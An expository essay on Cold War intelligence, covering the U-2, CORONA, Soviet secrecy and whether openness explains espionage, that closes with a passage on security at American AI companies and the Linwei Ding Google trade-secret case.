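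An atomic explosion splits atoms into lighter radioactive ones, which drift away on the wind. Some decay within days and others last for years, so chemists can estimate the age of a sample from the proportions that remain. The mixture also differs slightly between uranium and plutonium bombs.

The private contractor Tracerlab and the Los Alamos laboratory analysed the samples independently. The Navy found similar debris in rainwater from Alaska and Washington. British aircraft collected more after the Americans warned London that the cloud would pass north of Scotland. Without the warning, the British might have missed the cloud, because their next routine flight was not due until 14 September. Meteorologists then traced the winds backwards to find out when the cloud had formed. The Air Force's experts concluded that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb between 27 and 30 August.

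Meanwhile the CIA's estimators were so cut off from this work that on 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the test, they repeated their forecast of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb. They had explained away the reports of calcium from Bitterfeld, but nobody could dismiss fresh plutonium debris that several laboratories had measured.

However, the method worked only after a bomb had exploded, and it did not show how many more there were. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence estimated that Soviet bombers could already attack the north-western United States with atomic weapons. The Soviet Union still had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951. Soviet leaders had not known that the Americans could detect a test from so far away, but spies in the British embassy soon told them how it had been done.

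### The Killian panel

In August 1953, the best available photographs of the Soviet interior were ones the German air force had taken during the Second World War, according to *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the agency's own history of its spy planes. They covered little of the country beyond the Volga. American aircraft flew along the Soviet borders and occasionally crossed them, once getting 450 miles into Siberia. But from April 1950 Soviet fighters attacked any aircraft that came close, and by the end of 1952 they had shot down at least three American ones.

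In 1953 an American military attaché saw a new jet bomber at an airfield south of Moscow. NATO named it the Bison, and it looked equal to the American B-52, which was just going into production. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, warned that a surprise attack might destroy 85% of the bombers meant to deliver America's nuclear weapons. In March 1954 President Eisenhower asked his scientific advisers how to reduce the danger of surprise.

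James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recruited 42 scientists and engineers to answer him. A group of six under Edwin Land, the inventor of the instant camera, studied intelligence. Land recalled that the group asked generals and admirals questions the officers could not answer, and came away worried.

In its final report of February 1955, the panel explained why it preferred instruments. Border zones, security police and informers had made it "exceedingly difficult" to learn anything important through covert operations inside Russia, so "we must more and more depend upon science and technology". The State Department's *Central Intelligence Agency Comments on the Report of the Technological Capabilities Panel* reproduces the passage.

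The panel still recommended a heavy long-term investment in agents, and the CIA replied that it would need about 10% more case officers, the staff who recruit and run them. But the agency understood the recommendation to mean building networks outside the communist countries. It thought these networks might not become important for 20 years, so it could hardly expect them to help count Soviet bombers in 1955.

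Land's group had found a quicker answer in a spy plane proposed by Kelly Johnson, the chief designer at the aircraft maker Lockheed. It would fly above 70,000 feet, but the Air Force had turned it down. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bomber force, walked out of a briefing on it, saying he was not interested in a plane with no wheels or guns. Land thought the CIA should have the plane instead. Allen Dulles, the agency's director, was reluctant because he believed his business was human agents and secret communications. Land and Killian bypassed him and went to Eisenhower, who approved the project in November 1954. The president wanted civilians to run it because he thought sending uniformed pilots over Russia would legally be an act of war.

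### Open Skies and the balloons

While Lockheed was building the plane, Eisenhower tried to get the photographs by agreement. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, he proposed that each country let the other photograph its military installations from the air and provide it with airfields for the flights. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, rejected this "Open Skies" plan almost at once. Eisenhower had expected this and had said beforehand, "if they don't accept it, we'll fly the U-2".

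Khrushchev's refusal made sense because the exchange would have favored the United States. Soviet officials could already learn a good deal about American bases from newspapers, maps and congressional hearings, so they had less to gain from photographs than the Americans did. They also had more to lose, because the Soviet Union had fewer weapons than many Americans feared, and an accurate count would have exposed Khrushchev's bluff.

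The Air Force then tried balloons. In January and February 1956 it launched 516 of them from Western Europe in a project code-named GENETRIX. The balloons drifted east on the wind at an average height of 45,800 feet, photographing whatever lay below. Nobody could steer them. Many floated too far south, others came down early, and Soviet aircraft shot some down. The Americans eventually recovered 46 camera packages. Of these, 34 had useful pictures, about one package for every 15 balloons launched. One picture showed a large atomic complex at Dodonovo in Siberia.

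A steel bar in the balloons' rigging happened to resonate with the signals of a common Soviet radar. Western listening posts picked this up and found radars they had not known about. But the Soviet government displayed captured balloons and cameras in Moscow, and few people believed the American story that the balloons were for weather research. Eisenhower decided that the results weren't worth the irritation and stopped the launches.

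### How the U-2 worked

The U-2 was essentially a glider with a jet engine. At 70,000 feet the air is so thin that a jet engine produces only about 6% of its sea-level thrust, so the aircraft needed long, narrow wings to stay up and had to be extremely light. Johnson designed the frame to withstand 2.5 times the force of gravity, less than half the military standard. Three bolts held the tail on, and the wings doubled as fuel tanks. He used one engine because a second would have added weight, and a twin-engined plane that lost an engine would still have had to descend to about 34,000 feet, where Soviet fighters would have shot it down.

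The camera was as hard to design as the aircraft. Standard aerial cameras of the time could make out objects 20 to 25 feet across from a height of 33,000 feet. The U-2 would fly at more than twice that height, and interpreters wanted to see objects smaller than 10 feet across. A larger camera had photographed three-inch golf balls from 34,000 feet, but it weighed more than a ton, and the U-2 could carry only about 450 pounds.

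James Baker, a Harvard astronomer in Land's group, designed new lenses using a computer to calculate how light would pass through them. The lens of his most successful camera had a focal length of 36 inches and swung from side to side to photograph the ground from one horizon to the other. The camera recorded up to 100 lines in each millimetre of film. From 70,000 feet, each line corresponded to a strip of ground about nine inches wide. Haze and vibration made real photographs coarser, and an interpreter needs several lines across an object to recognize it, but the pictures were easily good enough to tell one type of aircraft from another.

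The project was cheap by military standards. Lockheed built the first 20 aircraft for $18,977,597, including its profit, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records. The Air Force supplied the engines separately.

### Five flights and the bomber gap

Eisenhower worried most that a flight could start a war. CIA officials assured him that Soviet radar would probably miss the U-2 or pick it up only vaguely. But the agency's own scientific office had concluded in May 1956 that "detection can therefore be assumed", though it doubted that the Soviets could follow the plane consistently. The project's leaders seem to have paid little attention to this conclusion.

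The first U-2 flight over the Soviet Union, on 4 July 1956, photographed the shipyards at Leningrad. The next day a second plane flew past Moscow and photographed the factory that made the Bison. Soviet radar detected both flights. On some of the film from that month, interpreters could see fighters far below the U-2, climbing towards it and falling away. After five flights in a week the Soviet government protested, and Eisenhower suspended the programme. He remarked that the American reaction to such flights over the United States would be "drastic".

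Those five flights were enough to change the estimate of Soviet bombers. At an air show in 1955, 10 Bison bombers had flown past, circled out of sight and come past again, and observers had counted more than 30. Early in 1956 the Air Force's chief of staff, Nathan Twining, told the Senate that the Soviet Union already had more Bisons than the United States had B-52s, a supposed lead known as the "bomber gap". The Air Force put the number of Soviet Bisons at almost 100, and officials projected that the Soviet Union would have several hundred heavy bombers by about 1960.

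The U-2s photographed nine bases for long-range bombers, and the pictures showed no Bisons at any of them. Some Bisons could have been elsewhere, but few places had the long runways, fuel and hangars needed for a force of 100, so a large Bison force was unlikely. That conclusion held up, and the Soviet Union never had more than about 200 heavy bombers of all types in those years. Dulles called the pictures "million-dollar" photography. They probably saved much more than that, because the White House used them to turn down Air Force requests for extra B-52s.

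The pictures were less useful outside the White House. When the CIA lowered its figures for Bison production in November 1956, secrecy kept it from explaining why, and some members of Congress suspected that the administration had ordered the change to hold down military spending. Many of the CIA's analysts had no access to the photographs either. Secrecy limited the use of the CIA's assessment much as it had limited the use Soviet physicists could make of stolen bomb designs.

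### Looking for missiles along the railways

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November 1959 Khrushchev boasted to journalists that a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. The American defence secretary, Neil McElroy, had already told senators that the Soviet Union might have three times as many ICBMs as the United States in the early 1960s.

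The U-2 was poorly suited to settling this argument because a missile could be anywhere, whereas interpreters had needed to look only at known airfields to disprove the bomber gap. Analysts narrowed the search by reasoning that the first Soviet ICBM was too big to move by road. They had pictures of railway tracks running up to the launch pad at the Tyuratam test range, so Dulles proposed flying along the railways. A flight in February 1960 found no missile sites. The Air Force still maintained that the Soviets had deployed as many as 100 missiles, while the Army, the Navy and the CIA doubted that they had deployed any.

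Eisenhower could have resolved more of this by allowing more flights, but he approved none between early March 1958 and July 1959. In February 1960, as he prepared for a summit with Khrushchev in Paris, he told his advisers that if the Soviets shot down a U-2, they could put it on display in Moscow and destroy his reputation for honesty.

U-2 flights were becoming more dangerous. On 14 March 1960 the head of the U-2 staff passed on an Air Force assessment that a new Soviet anti-aircraft missile had a high probability of hitting a plane at 70,000 feet if the missile crew had enough warning. On 9 April Soviet radar tracked a U-2 from early in its flight, and Khrushchev later wrote that the plane escaped only because the missile crews were slow to fire. Richard Bissell, who ran the programme, did not recommend stopping. The Soviet government did not protest the 9 April flight, and Eisenhower's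 science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, thought this was "virtually inviting us to repeat the sortie".

The next flight, on 1 May, was the last. A missile brought down Francis Gary Powers on a route that would have taken him over suspected ICBM sites in the north. CIA officials had told Eisenhower to assume that no pilot would survive a crash, and the government put out its prepared story about a lost weather plane. Khrushchev then revealed that he had the pilot, and the Paris summit collapsed. Land and Killian had argued in 1956 that the United States should admit to such flights if it lost a plane, but officials had never considered the idea further.

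By then the U-2s had photographed about 1.3 million square miles, or 15%, of the Soviet Union. Pedlow and Welzenbach count 24 deep flights in four years, including the one that failed.

### CORONA

In 1955 the Killian panel recommended starting work on very small satellites, but it thought large surveillance satellites would have to wait for the rockets that the ICBM programme was developing. CORONA, a joint project of the CIA and the Air Force, used one of the new military rockets to put a camera into an orbit that passed over both poles. As the Earth turned beneath the satellite, each orbit crossed a different strip of Soviet territory. The exposed film wound into a capsule, which dropped back through the atmosphere and opened a parachute over the Pacific near Hawaii. An aircraft trailing hooks caught it in mid-air.

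For more than a year almost every launch failed in some way. The first film came back in August 1960, less than four months after the Soviets shot down Powers. That flight photographed about 1.65 million square miles of the Soviet Union, more than all the U-2 missions combined. The pictures were much worse than the U-2's. Interpreters could at first make out only objects at least 40 feet or so across, although engineers had reduced this to about six feet by the late 1960s. Clouds spoiled many frames, and analysts could see nothing until the capsule came down. But the satellite put no pilot at risk, and the Soviet Union was in a weak position to complain, because its own satellites had been crossing other countries since Sputnik.

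Even a 40-foot resolution was enough to identify ICBM sites. The missiles themselves were too small to see, but a site of that period had large concrete pads, fences and its own branch railway. The wide coverage also meant that analysts could at last treat finding no sites as evidence against a large force. A search of 15% of the country could miss such a force, but repeated searches of most of the places served by railways probably would not.

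The table shows how forecasts fell across successive National Intelligence Estimates, the joint judgements of the American intelligence agencies. It gives the main forecast from each, though the Air Force often dissented with a higher one.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force expected or believed to exist |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 |
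| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Actual number, September 1961 | Four launchers at Plesetsk, in the north, and two at the Tyuratam test range |

More than half of the fall had come by February 1960, before any satellite had returned film, so CORONA can explain only part of it. CIA analysts had noticed a long pause in Soviet missile tests and correctly concluded that the engineers were having trouble, whereas the Air Force thought the missile was ready for deployment. From June 1959, American aircraft flying along the Iranian border also recorded the radio signals that ICBMs sent back during tests. Penkovsky, the GRU colonel, told his handlers in 1961 that the missile force was small.

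Satellites were mainly responsible for the last reduction, between June and September 1961. It mattered more than its size suggests, because 100 Soviet launchers might have destroyed many American bomber bases in a surprise attack, which six could not have done. Even so, the June estimate was still at least eight times too high after the United States had been taking photographs from orbit for ten months.

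### Did the lack of agents cause the change?

The Killian panel said it turned to technology because agents were scarce, which is the most direct evidence that the shortage drove the change. Bissell had come to the same view on his own. In a late 1953 study for the CIA, he looked for ways to use secret operations against the Soviet bloc and concluded that "very little could be done". By then the agency had lost nearly all the agents it had parachuted in.

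But the panel's members were scientists and engineers, and they recommended solutions from their own fields. Baker later designed the U-2's lenses through a company he set up to do so. Dulles, who knew the most about agents, had to be persuaded to support the aircraft. If officials had turned to it simply because agents no longer worked, he should have been the first to ask for it.

Some of the instruments also came before the failure of the agents. In September 1947 Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, ordered a system for detecting nuclear tests. The CIA was created that same month and began sending agents across the border two years later. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted the detection system to help avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". As early as 1946, Richard Leghorn, who had commanded a reconnaissance group in the war, was arguing for high-altitude flights over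 a possible enemy in peacetime. Fear of surprise attack was reason enough for both men. Because of that fear, Americans most wanted to know how many bombers and missiles the Soviets had and where they were. Aerial photography was better suited to finding this out than most agents were, because an agent at one airfield could not see what was at the others.

Both superpowers would probably have built reconnaissance aircraft and satellites even if the Soviet Union had been easy to spy on. The Suez crisis of 1956 involved countries where Americans could travel and talk to almost anyone. That August, U-2s flew over the eastern Mediterranean and found large numbers of British troops on Malta and Cyprus. Britain was America's closest ally, and the United States had many contacts there, yet Eisenhower still relied on aerial photographs to follow the preparations for an attack on Egypt. The Soviet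 Union also began flying photographic satellites in 1962, although it had many agents in the West.

The United States turned to these methods when technology made them possible. It needed photographs just as much in 1950, but no aircraft could then fly high enough to take them safely. Baker's computer took 16 days to do the calculations for one of his later lenses, which would once have taken years. Satellites became possible only after long-range rockets were developed.

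The lack of agents is most useful in explaining why Eisenhower accepted so much risk. He thought the flights might start a war, hated the protests and cut the programme back whenever he could, but he did not cancel it until he lost a plane. A president with a few good sources in the Soviet air force and missile industry would have had much less reason to continue the flights.

### What cameras could not see

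Photographs were less helpful about intentions, because they could show that armies were gathering without showing which way they would go. During the Suez crisis, a committee of American analysts used U-2 pictures and other reports to predict a joint Israeli, British and French attack on Egypt three days before it happened. But on 28 October, the day before the war began, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told Eisenhower that Israel was about to attack Jordan.

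They also revealed little about how good a design was. In April 1960 a U-2 photographed two new types of radar at Saryshagan, a test site in Kazakhstan. Interpreters could measure the aerials, but how well a radar picks out a target depends on the electronics inside, which the photographs didn't show. The Americans got that kind of information about aircraft radars almost 20 years later, from documents Tolkachev stole.

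The Soviet biological weapons programme presented both difficulties, because the work took place indoors and the same equipment could also serve peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned such weapons and then greatly expanded its work on them. It placed much of the new research in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that made vaccines and other medical products.

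American satellites photographed several of the sites, including an isolated testing ground on Vozrozhdeniya, an island in the Aral Sea, and a guarded military compound at Sverdlovsk in the Urals. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from the compound and killed at least 66 people downwind. When rumours of the deaths reached the West, analysts went back to their pictures of the city and found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination vehicles.

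Soviet officials said that the victims had eaten infected meat. The American government did not believe them, and by 1984 it was formally accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the convention. Some outside scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought the meat explanation was plausible. More photographs would not have settled the matter, because anthrax for a weapon grows in the same kind of tank as bacteria for a vaccine, and a satellite could photograph only the roof of the building. The analysts were right that a programme existed, but they had little idea of its size or of what its scientists had achieved.

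In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to Paris. He disclosed facts that photographs from aircraft or satellites would not have shown. He explained that Biopreparat was a front for a weapons programme with thousands of staff, far larger than Western governments had thought. Its scientists had produced a strain of plague that resisted antibiotics, and his own institute had studied how to turn microbes into a fine powder that would spread through the air.

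Pasechnik was a single source, and he could have been exaggerating. American and British officials took him seriously enough to confront the Soviet leadership in 1990, and their inspectors visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, where their hosts denied everything. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the programme had existed, and Biopreparat's former deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, left for the United States and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said. By then the programme had been violating the convention for nearly 20 years under regular satellite observation.

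## Did openness cause the difference?

By June 1945 Soviet physicists had a detailed description of an American atomic bomb that nobody had yet tested. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for nearly 20 years before a defector told the West how large it was. The obvious explanation is that the United States was open and the Soviet Union was closed, but other explanations would also fit both cases. The table lists what we should expect to find if each explanation is right.

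| Explanation | What ought to be true |
|---|---|
| The leader has more worth stealing | Technology flows from leader to follower, however open either country is |
| Communism attracted recruits in the West | Soviet collection shrinks as Western communism fades |
| The wartime alliance lowered barriers | Most of the leakage dates from 1941–45 |
| The two sides wanted different things | Each side uses spies to learn designs and cameras to count weapons |
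| The surviving records are uneven | Only the spy files show a gap, and other evidence does not |
| One side was open and the other closed | Leakage is greatest where outsiders can meet people who hold secrets, and falls where the state prevents such contact |

### The leader has more worth stealing

Countries that are behind in technology have copied the leaders for centuries, under all kinds of government. Glitz and Meyersson, the economists who studied the Stasi's files, begin their working paper with two monks who smuggled silkworm eggs out of China in the sixth century and broke its monopoly on silk. They also describe American agents who toured Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, looking for new machines and workers who could run them. The young United States was hardly a closed society, but it was behind Britain in technology. The economist Philip Hanson,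 in *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin*, likewise treats Soviet borrowing as normal for a country that industrialized late.

This is the best explanation of why technology mostly moved from west to east. It can't show whether being closed protects a country that leads, because the Soviet Union led in so few fields. One of them was uranium centrifuges, where the result was mixed. Zippe took an early design home with him, but the Soviet Union kept its industrial plant secret.

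The West's lead in technology also has little bearing on how well each side could assess the other's strength, since both badly wanted to know it. In 1980 the United States published a defence budget of $168 billion. The Soviet Union published one of 17.1 billion rubles, less than its people spent on sugar and sweets in state shops. A Swedish institute estimated the true figure at 48.7 billion rubles, and the CIA estimated it at 94 billion, more than five times the official figure. A gap in openness would make one country's budget so much harder to find out than the other's, which a gap in technology would not do.

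### Ideology and the wartime alliance

Los Alamos was a closed laboratory and still leaked, which is hard to explain by openness alone. Fuchs and Hall were communists who volunteered, and Fuchs arrived as a member of an allied delegation. According to The Nation, Earl Browder, the leader of the American Communist Party, passed volunteers to the KGB and pointed out secret party members who might be useful. The atomic thefts therefore point to ideology and the alliance as explanations.

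A comparison with Sarov, the Soviet weapons laboratory, suggests that conditions inside the laboratories do not explain the difference by themselves. Sarov and Los Alamos were about equally closed. Both had fences and censors, and both employed people who might have talked. But the United States was a more open country than the Soviet Union. Hall could go to New York on leave and look for a Soviet official until he found one, whereas the KGB caught a technician from the nuclear weapons ministry by watching the few foreigners he could approach.

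The alliance also worked in both directions. The Soviet Union was America's ally as much as America was the Soviet Union's, yet the Americans came out of the war with no agents there. (They had no peacetime intelligence service until 1947, so they may not have tried very hard.)

The Soviet services lost both advantages soon after the war. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Canada, defected in 1945. That November Elizabeth Bentley, an American who had taken over two networks of communist informants, went to the FBI, as CrimeReads recounts. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* analysed a US government database of 148 Americans caught spying between 1945 and 1998 and found that ideology "diminished sharply after the 1940s" as a motive.

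Money became a more common motive for American spies. PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research centre on personnel security, found that it was the only or main motive for 44% of those who began spying between 1947 and 1979, and for 63% of those who began in the 1980s. Commitment to another country or cause, including communism, accounted for 22% of the first group and 18% of the second. These figures leave out the wartime agents, so they probably understate how far ideology declined as a motive.

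Ideology and the alliance can explain the atomic spies, but not why Soviet collection kept growing as believers disappeared. The KGB set up its technology directorate in 1970. The Department of Defense loosely counted well over 4,000 Soviet military research projects a year that benefited from Western technology in the late 1970s, and over 5,000 a year in the early 1980s.

Of the 140 spies whose recruitment Fischer could classify, 87 volunteered, friends or relatives recruited 24, and foreign intelligence services recruited only 29. Soviet officers in America therefore did not need to be good at spotting traitors, as long as traitors could find them. But the authorities caught almost 40% of the volunteers in the act.

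### What each side wanted

Different aims explain some of the difference in methods. American officials mainly wanted to know how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union had, and cameras were good at showing that. The Soviet Union also flew photographic satellites, even though it had many agents. When the Americans wanted to know how a radar worked, they relied on Tolkachev, much as Soviet engineers relied on stolen documents about the F-18.

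But the CIA also wanted agents, and it parachuted them into the Soviet Union despite heavy losses. American aims can explain why the United States built the U-2 and CORONA, but not why it had so few agents.

### Uneven records

Historians owe much of what they know about Soviet successes to luck. American codebreakers could read some Soviet telegrams because the makers of the Soviet cipher pads had printed some pages twice. A main source on the atomic spies is the notes that Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer turned journalist, took on KGB files. He saw operational files that were still closed to Western researchers, according to The New Republic's *Spies*. The Stasi's database survived by chance. No similar accident has exposed the records of the CIA or MI6, so the West may have had more spies than anyone outside those services knows.

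Soviet successes are missing from the record as well. According to The New York Review of Books, slightly more than half of the 349 people the KGB had given cover names were still unidentified when the Venona project ended in 1980. The Wilson Quarterly (2009) notes that the history Vassiliev wrote with Haynes and Klehr deals mainly with the years before the Cold War, and that nobody has yet told the later story coherently. This may be one reason communist idealists are so prominent in popular accounts of Soviet espionage.

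Some of the records are also exaggerated. The Nation suggests that Soviet officers reported people as agents when those people thought they were only chatting with friendly diplomats. A National Academies panel gave a similar warning about Vetrov's papers, which it identified as the basis of the 1985 white paper.

Some of the evidence does not depend on spy files. The United States would hardly have been so wrong about the first Soviet atomic bomb or the size of the Soviet missile force if it had had good secret sources. Soviet microprocessors with nearly the same part numbers as Intel's are good evidence of copying. The gap between what the two sides obtained by spying was real, though the records leave its size uncertain.

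### Closing a border and tightening an embargo

The Berlin Wall came fairly close to an ideal test of openness, which would change how open one country was and leave everything else alone. Until 1961 the Stasi could send informants to West Germany among the many people moving there. After East Germany built the wall, Glitz and Meyersson write, the Stasi put more effort into recruiting West Germans, particularly at universities. All of the roughly 190,000 items in its database arrived after the wall went up. The Stasi could manage without the open border because West German universities and firms were still easy to approach.

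Glitz and Meyersson describe East German industrial espionage as largely a response to the Western embargo, and East Germany relied on it more as the Reagan administration tightened controls. If the West had sold everything freely, more of its technology would probably have reached the East, but with less espionage, because East German firms could have bought what the Stasi stole for them.

Contact also seems to have mattered, since Soviet collectors appear to have gone after American technology where they had the most business contacts. About 60% of the documents and equipment that Soviet evaluators rated most significant were American in origin, according to the Department of Defense. But most successful Soviet operations took place outside the United States, in countries that traded more with the Soviet bloc, according to The Diplomat, which drew on the CIA's 1982 report.

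The closed side also produced very valuable volunteers who spied for the West, so strict control did not prevent disloyalty. But Popov, Penkovsky and Pasechnik all had jobs that brought them into contact with foreigners, though Tolkachev did not.

### What secrecy cost the Soviet state

A state that closes itself off also makes its own work harder. *Secrecy and State Capacity*, by the economist Mark Harrison (2017), reviews two decades of research in former Soviet archives on how much secrecy hindered the Soviet state. Soviet officials had no general right to information. Their superiors told them only what they needed for a particular task, and could stop telling them at any time.

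Paperwork was the most measurable burden of Soviet secrecy. In *Accounting for Secrets*, Harrison (2013) compares the secrecy rules to a turnover tax, which a government charges every time goods change hands. Officials had to record every transfer of a secret document, and because those records were also secret, they had to keep records of them too. When one KGB department in Soviet Lithuania changed heads in 1965, the outgoing and incoming heads signed for 1,400 pages of documents in files and 2,600 pages of ledgers that tracked correspondence.

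Harrison then classified 1,003 management files that the Lithuanian KGB had kept from 1954 to 1982. About 34% were about handling secret paperwork, and 20% were about police work, the next largest category. Harrison estimates that the burden of secrecy on American agencies in 2010 was about a tenth as large. He warns that archived files may be a poor guide to how officers spent their time, and that a light industry ministry may have had less of this work than the KGB.

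Fear of breaking secrecy rules also hampered Soviet administration. In 1947 Stalin introduced severe penalties for revealing state secrets by accident. The existence and location of each labour camp were secret, so a camp commandant could not legally order food, arrange a delivery by rail or pay a bill through the State Bank. Frightened officials wrote to their superiors, who set up committees that debated solutions for years and adopted none. The camps got by with improvised arrangements. The government's instructions for handling "secret" and "top secret" papers were top secret, so officials cleared only for secret papers could not read the rules they had to obey.

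Secrecy may have wasted talent as well. Anyone in a responsible job needed clearance to see secret papers, and the KGB decided who got it. In the Lithuanian city of Panevėžys in 1972, the KGB held 128 pieces of compromising evidence on 79 people in senior posts. Only three concerned something the person had recently chosen to do, such as going to church. Most of the rest concerned family background or events during and just after the war. Harrison thinks this system favoured conformists over able people, but he is cautious about how much damage it did. The KGB refused only about 7% of applications for clearance, and managers often kept people it had rejected.

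The Department of Defense thought secrecy slowed Soviet invention. Its 1985 white paper attributed Soviet dependence on Western innovation to weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, "excessive secrecy" and isolation from the West. A CIA analysis put more weight on incentives and supplies. American managers spent much of the day learning about markets and new techniques, while Soviet managers spent it trying to get materials and workers, and had little reason to ask what customers wanted. Secrecy was probably one of several causes, but neither study measured how much it contributed.

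If secrecy slowed Soviet research, it helped keep the Soviet Union behind and so gave it more reason to steal. Some of the apparent effect of the West's lead would then be an indirect effect of the difference in openness.

In *Secret Leviathan*, Harrison argues that a little secrecy makes a state more capable and that the Soviet Union had far too much. Anders Åslund (2023), reviewing the book, doubts that even a little helps. He points out that the Nordic countries have been extremely open since the eighteenth century and have some of the world's most capable governments.

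### Secrecy as bargaining power

Harrison thinks Soviet leaders accepted these costs mainly because secrecy protected their hold on power. But secrecy also promised an advantage over other countries, since a government that hides its weakness can bargain as if it were strong. An opponent that cannot count the government's missiles must allow that it may have many.

Soviet secrecy benefited Khrushchev for about four years after Sputnik, while American officials argued over a missile force that hardly existed. But the fear it created also helped the US Air Force argue for more bombers. The advantage ended when American satellite photographs showed how few launchers the Soviets had.

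Soviet governments also falsified the defence budget to help their negotiators. They started in 1930, when they wanted to join disarmament talks in Geneva, and resumed publishing true figures in 1936, after hopes of disarmament had collapsed. They began falsifying the budget again around 1960, when arms control talks with the United States were starting. This time the talks never really stopped, so the government never found a good moment to publish true figures again. By 1980 the official figure was so low that it mainly gave foreigners a reason to distrust Soviet negotiators.

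Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, wanted to publish the real budget to win back some trust. The party leadership agreed in November 1986, but officials then found they could not work it out, and one senior official suggested inventing an acceptable number. The armed forces bought weapons for far less than they cost to make, and ministries had hidden the subsidies in so many places that nobody could add them up.

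In May 1989 Gorbachev finally announced that Soviet defense spending was 77.3 billion rubles, almost four times the 20.2 billion in that year's published budget. Western experts did not believe the new figure either. Gorbachev himself didn't have the true figure, so even a spy in his office could not have stolen it. Secrecy had given Khrushchev some bargaining power when he wanted to look strong, but it was a handicap for Gorbachev, who wanted other governments to believe him.

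### How much openness explains

Soviet closure probably accounts for most of the American difficulty in assessing Soviet weapons. As a rough test, suppose the Soviet Union had been as open as the United States in the 1940s and 1950s but otherwise unchanged. American analysts could have read its scientific journals, visited its industrial towns and talked to people who had worked in its uranium mines. They might still have misread what they found, as they did with the calcium from Bitterfeld. But they would probably not have overestimated the Soviet missile force by a factor of eight, and Eisenhower would have had less reason to risk sending aircraft over Soviet territory.

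If the United States and its allies had been as closed as the Soviet Union but still as far ahead, Soviet engineers would have wanted Western technology just as much. The Soviet Union would have gone without most of the unclassified documents it collected and much of the chip-making equipment it bought through trading firms. It would probably still have had a few excellent agents, as the CIA did in Moscow. Fuchs might well have been one of them, since he was a committed communist and had begun spying before he went to America. But Gold would have found it much harder to reach him in New Mexico. Openness is therefore a better explanation for how much technology the Soviet bloc obtained than for the theft of the atomic bomb.

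## How open American and Chinese AI are today

Western openness helped the Soviet bloc because its collectors could meet Western engineers, read what they published and trade with their employers, and Western governments were slow to look for theft. The contrast between American and Chinese AI is less clear, because engineers move more freely in the United States but Chinese firms publish more of what they build. In 2026 the Chinese government and the leading American laboratories both became more guarded.

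### Who works in American laboratories

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, and the firms that built Cold War radars worked under government security rules. By contrast, the most advanced American AI belongs to a few private companies, which mostly decide for themselves whom to hire and how closely to watch their employees. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 people from industry, government and research, concluded that these companies face threats from foreign states that no company can handle alone. It called for vetting suited to people with access to sensitive AI, and a way for the government to share classified warnings with the laboratories. Several contributors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services, which gave them an interest in finding gaps.

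The companies also legally and openly employ foreigners, including Chinese citizens, which gives Chinese intelligence an advantage that Soviet intelligence lacked. A Soviet engineer could hardly have applied for a job at Hughes Aircraft, so the Polish service needed William Bell, who already worked there. Few Chinese engineers who join American AI companies intend to spy, but a foreign service may approach or threaten them later. If the companies refused to hire foreigners, they would probably lose a lot of talent, as the Manhattan Project would have if it had banned communist sympathizers. A ban on foreigners would not have kept out Bell or Theodore Hall, who were both Americans.

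### The Google engineer

The best-documented theft from an American AI developer is Linwei Ding's theft from Google. Aschenbrenner cited the case in 2024, before the trial. Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They would help a rival build a data centre for training large models, but they did not include the models.

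Ding had business reasons for taking the files. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China, Zhisuan. He offered potential investors an AI supercomputer based on a modified copy of Google's, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

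In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official said he had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the evidence did not prove this and threw out all seven espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the trade-secret counts, though he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

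Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google's losses of nearly $190,000. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

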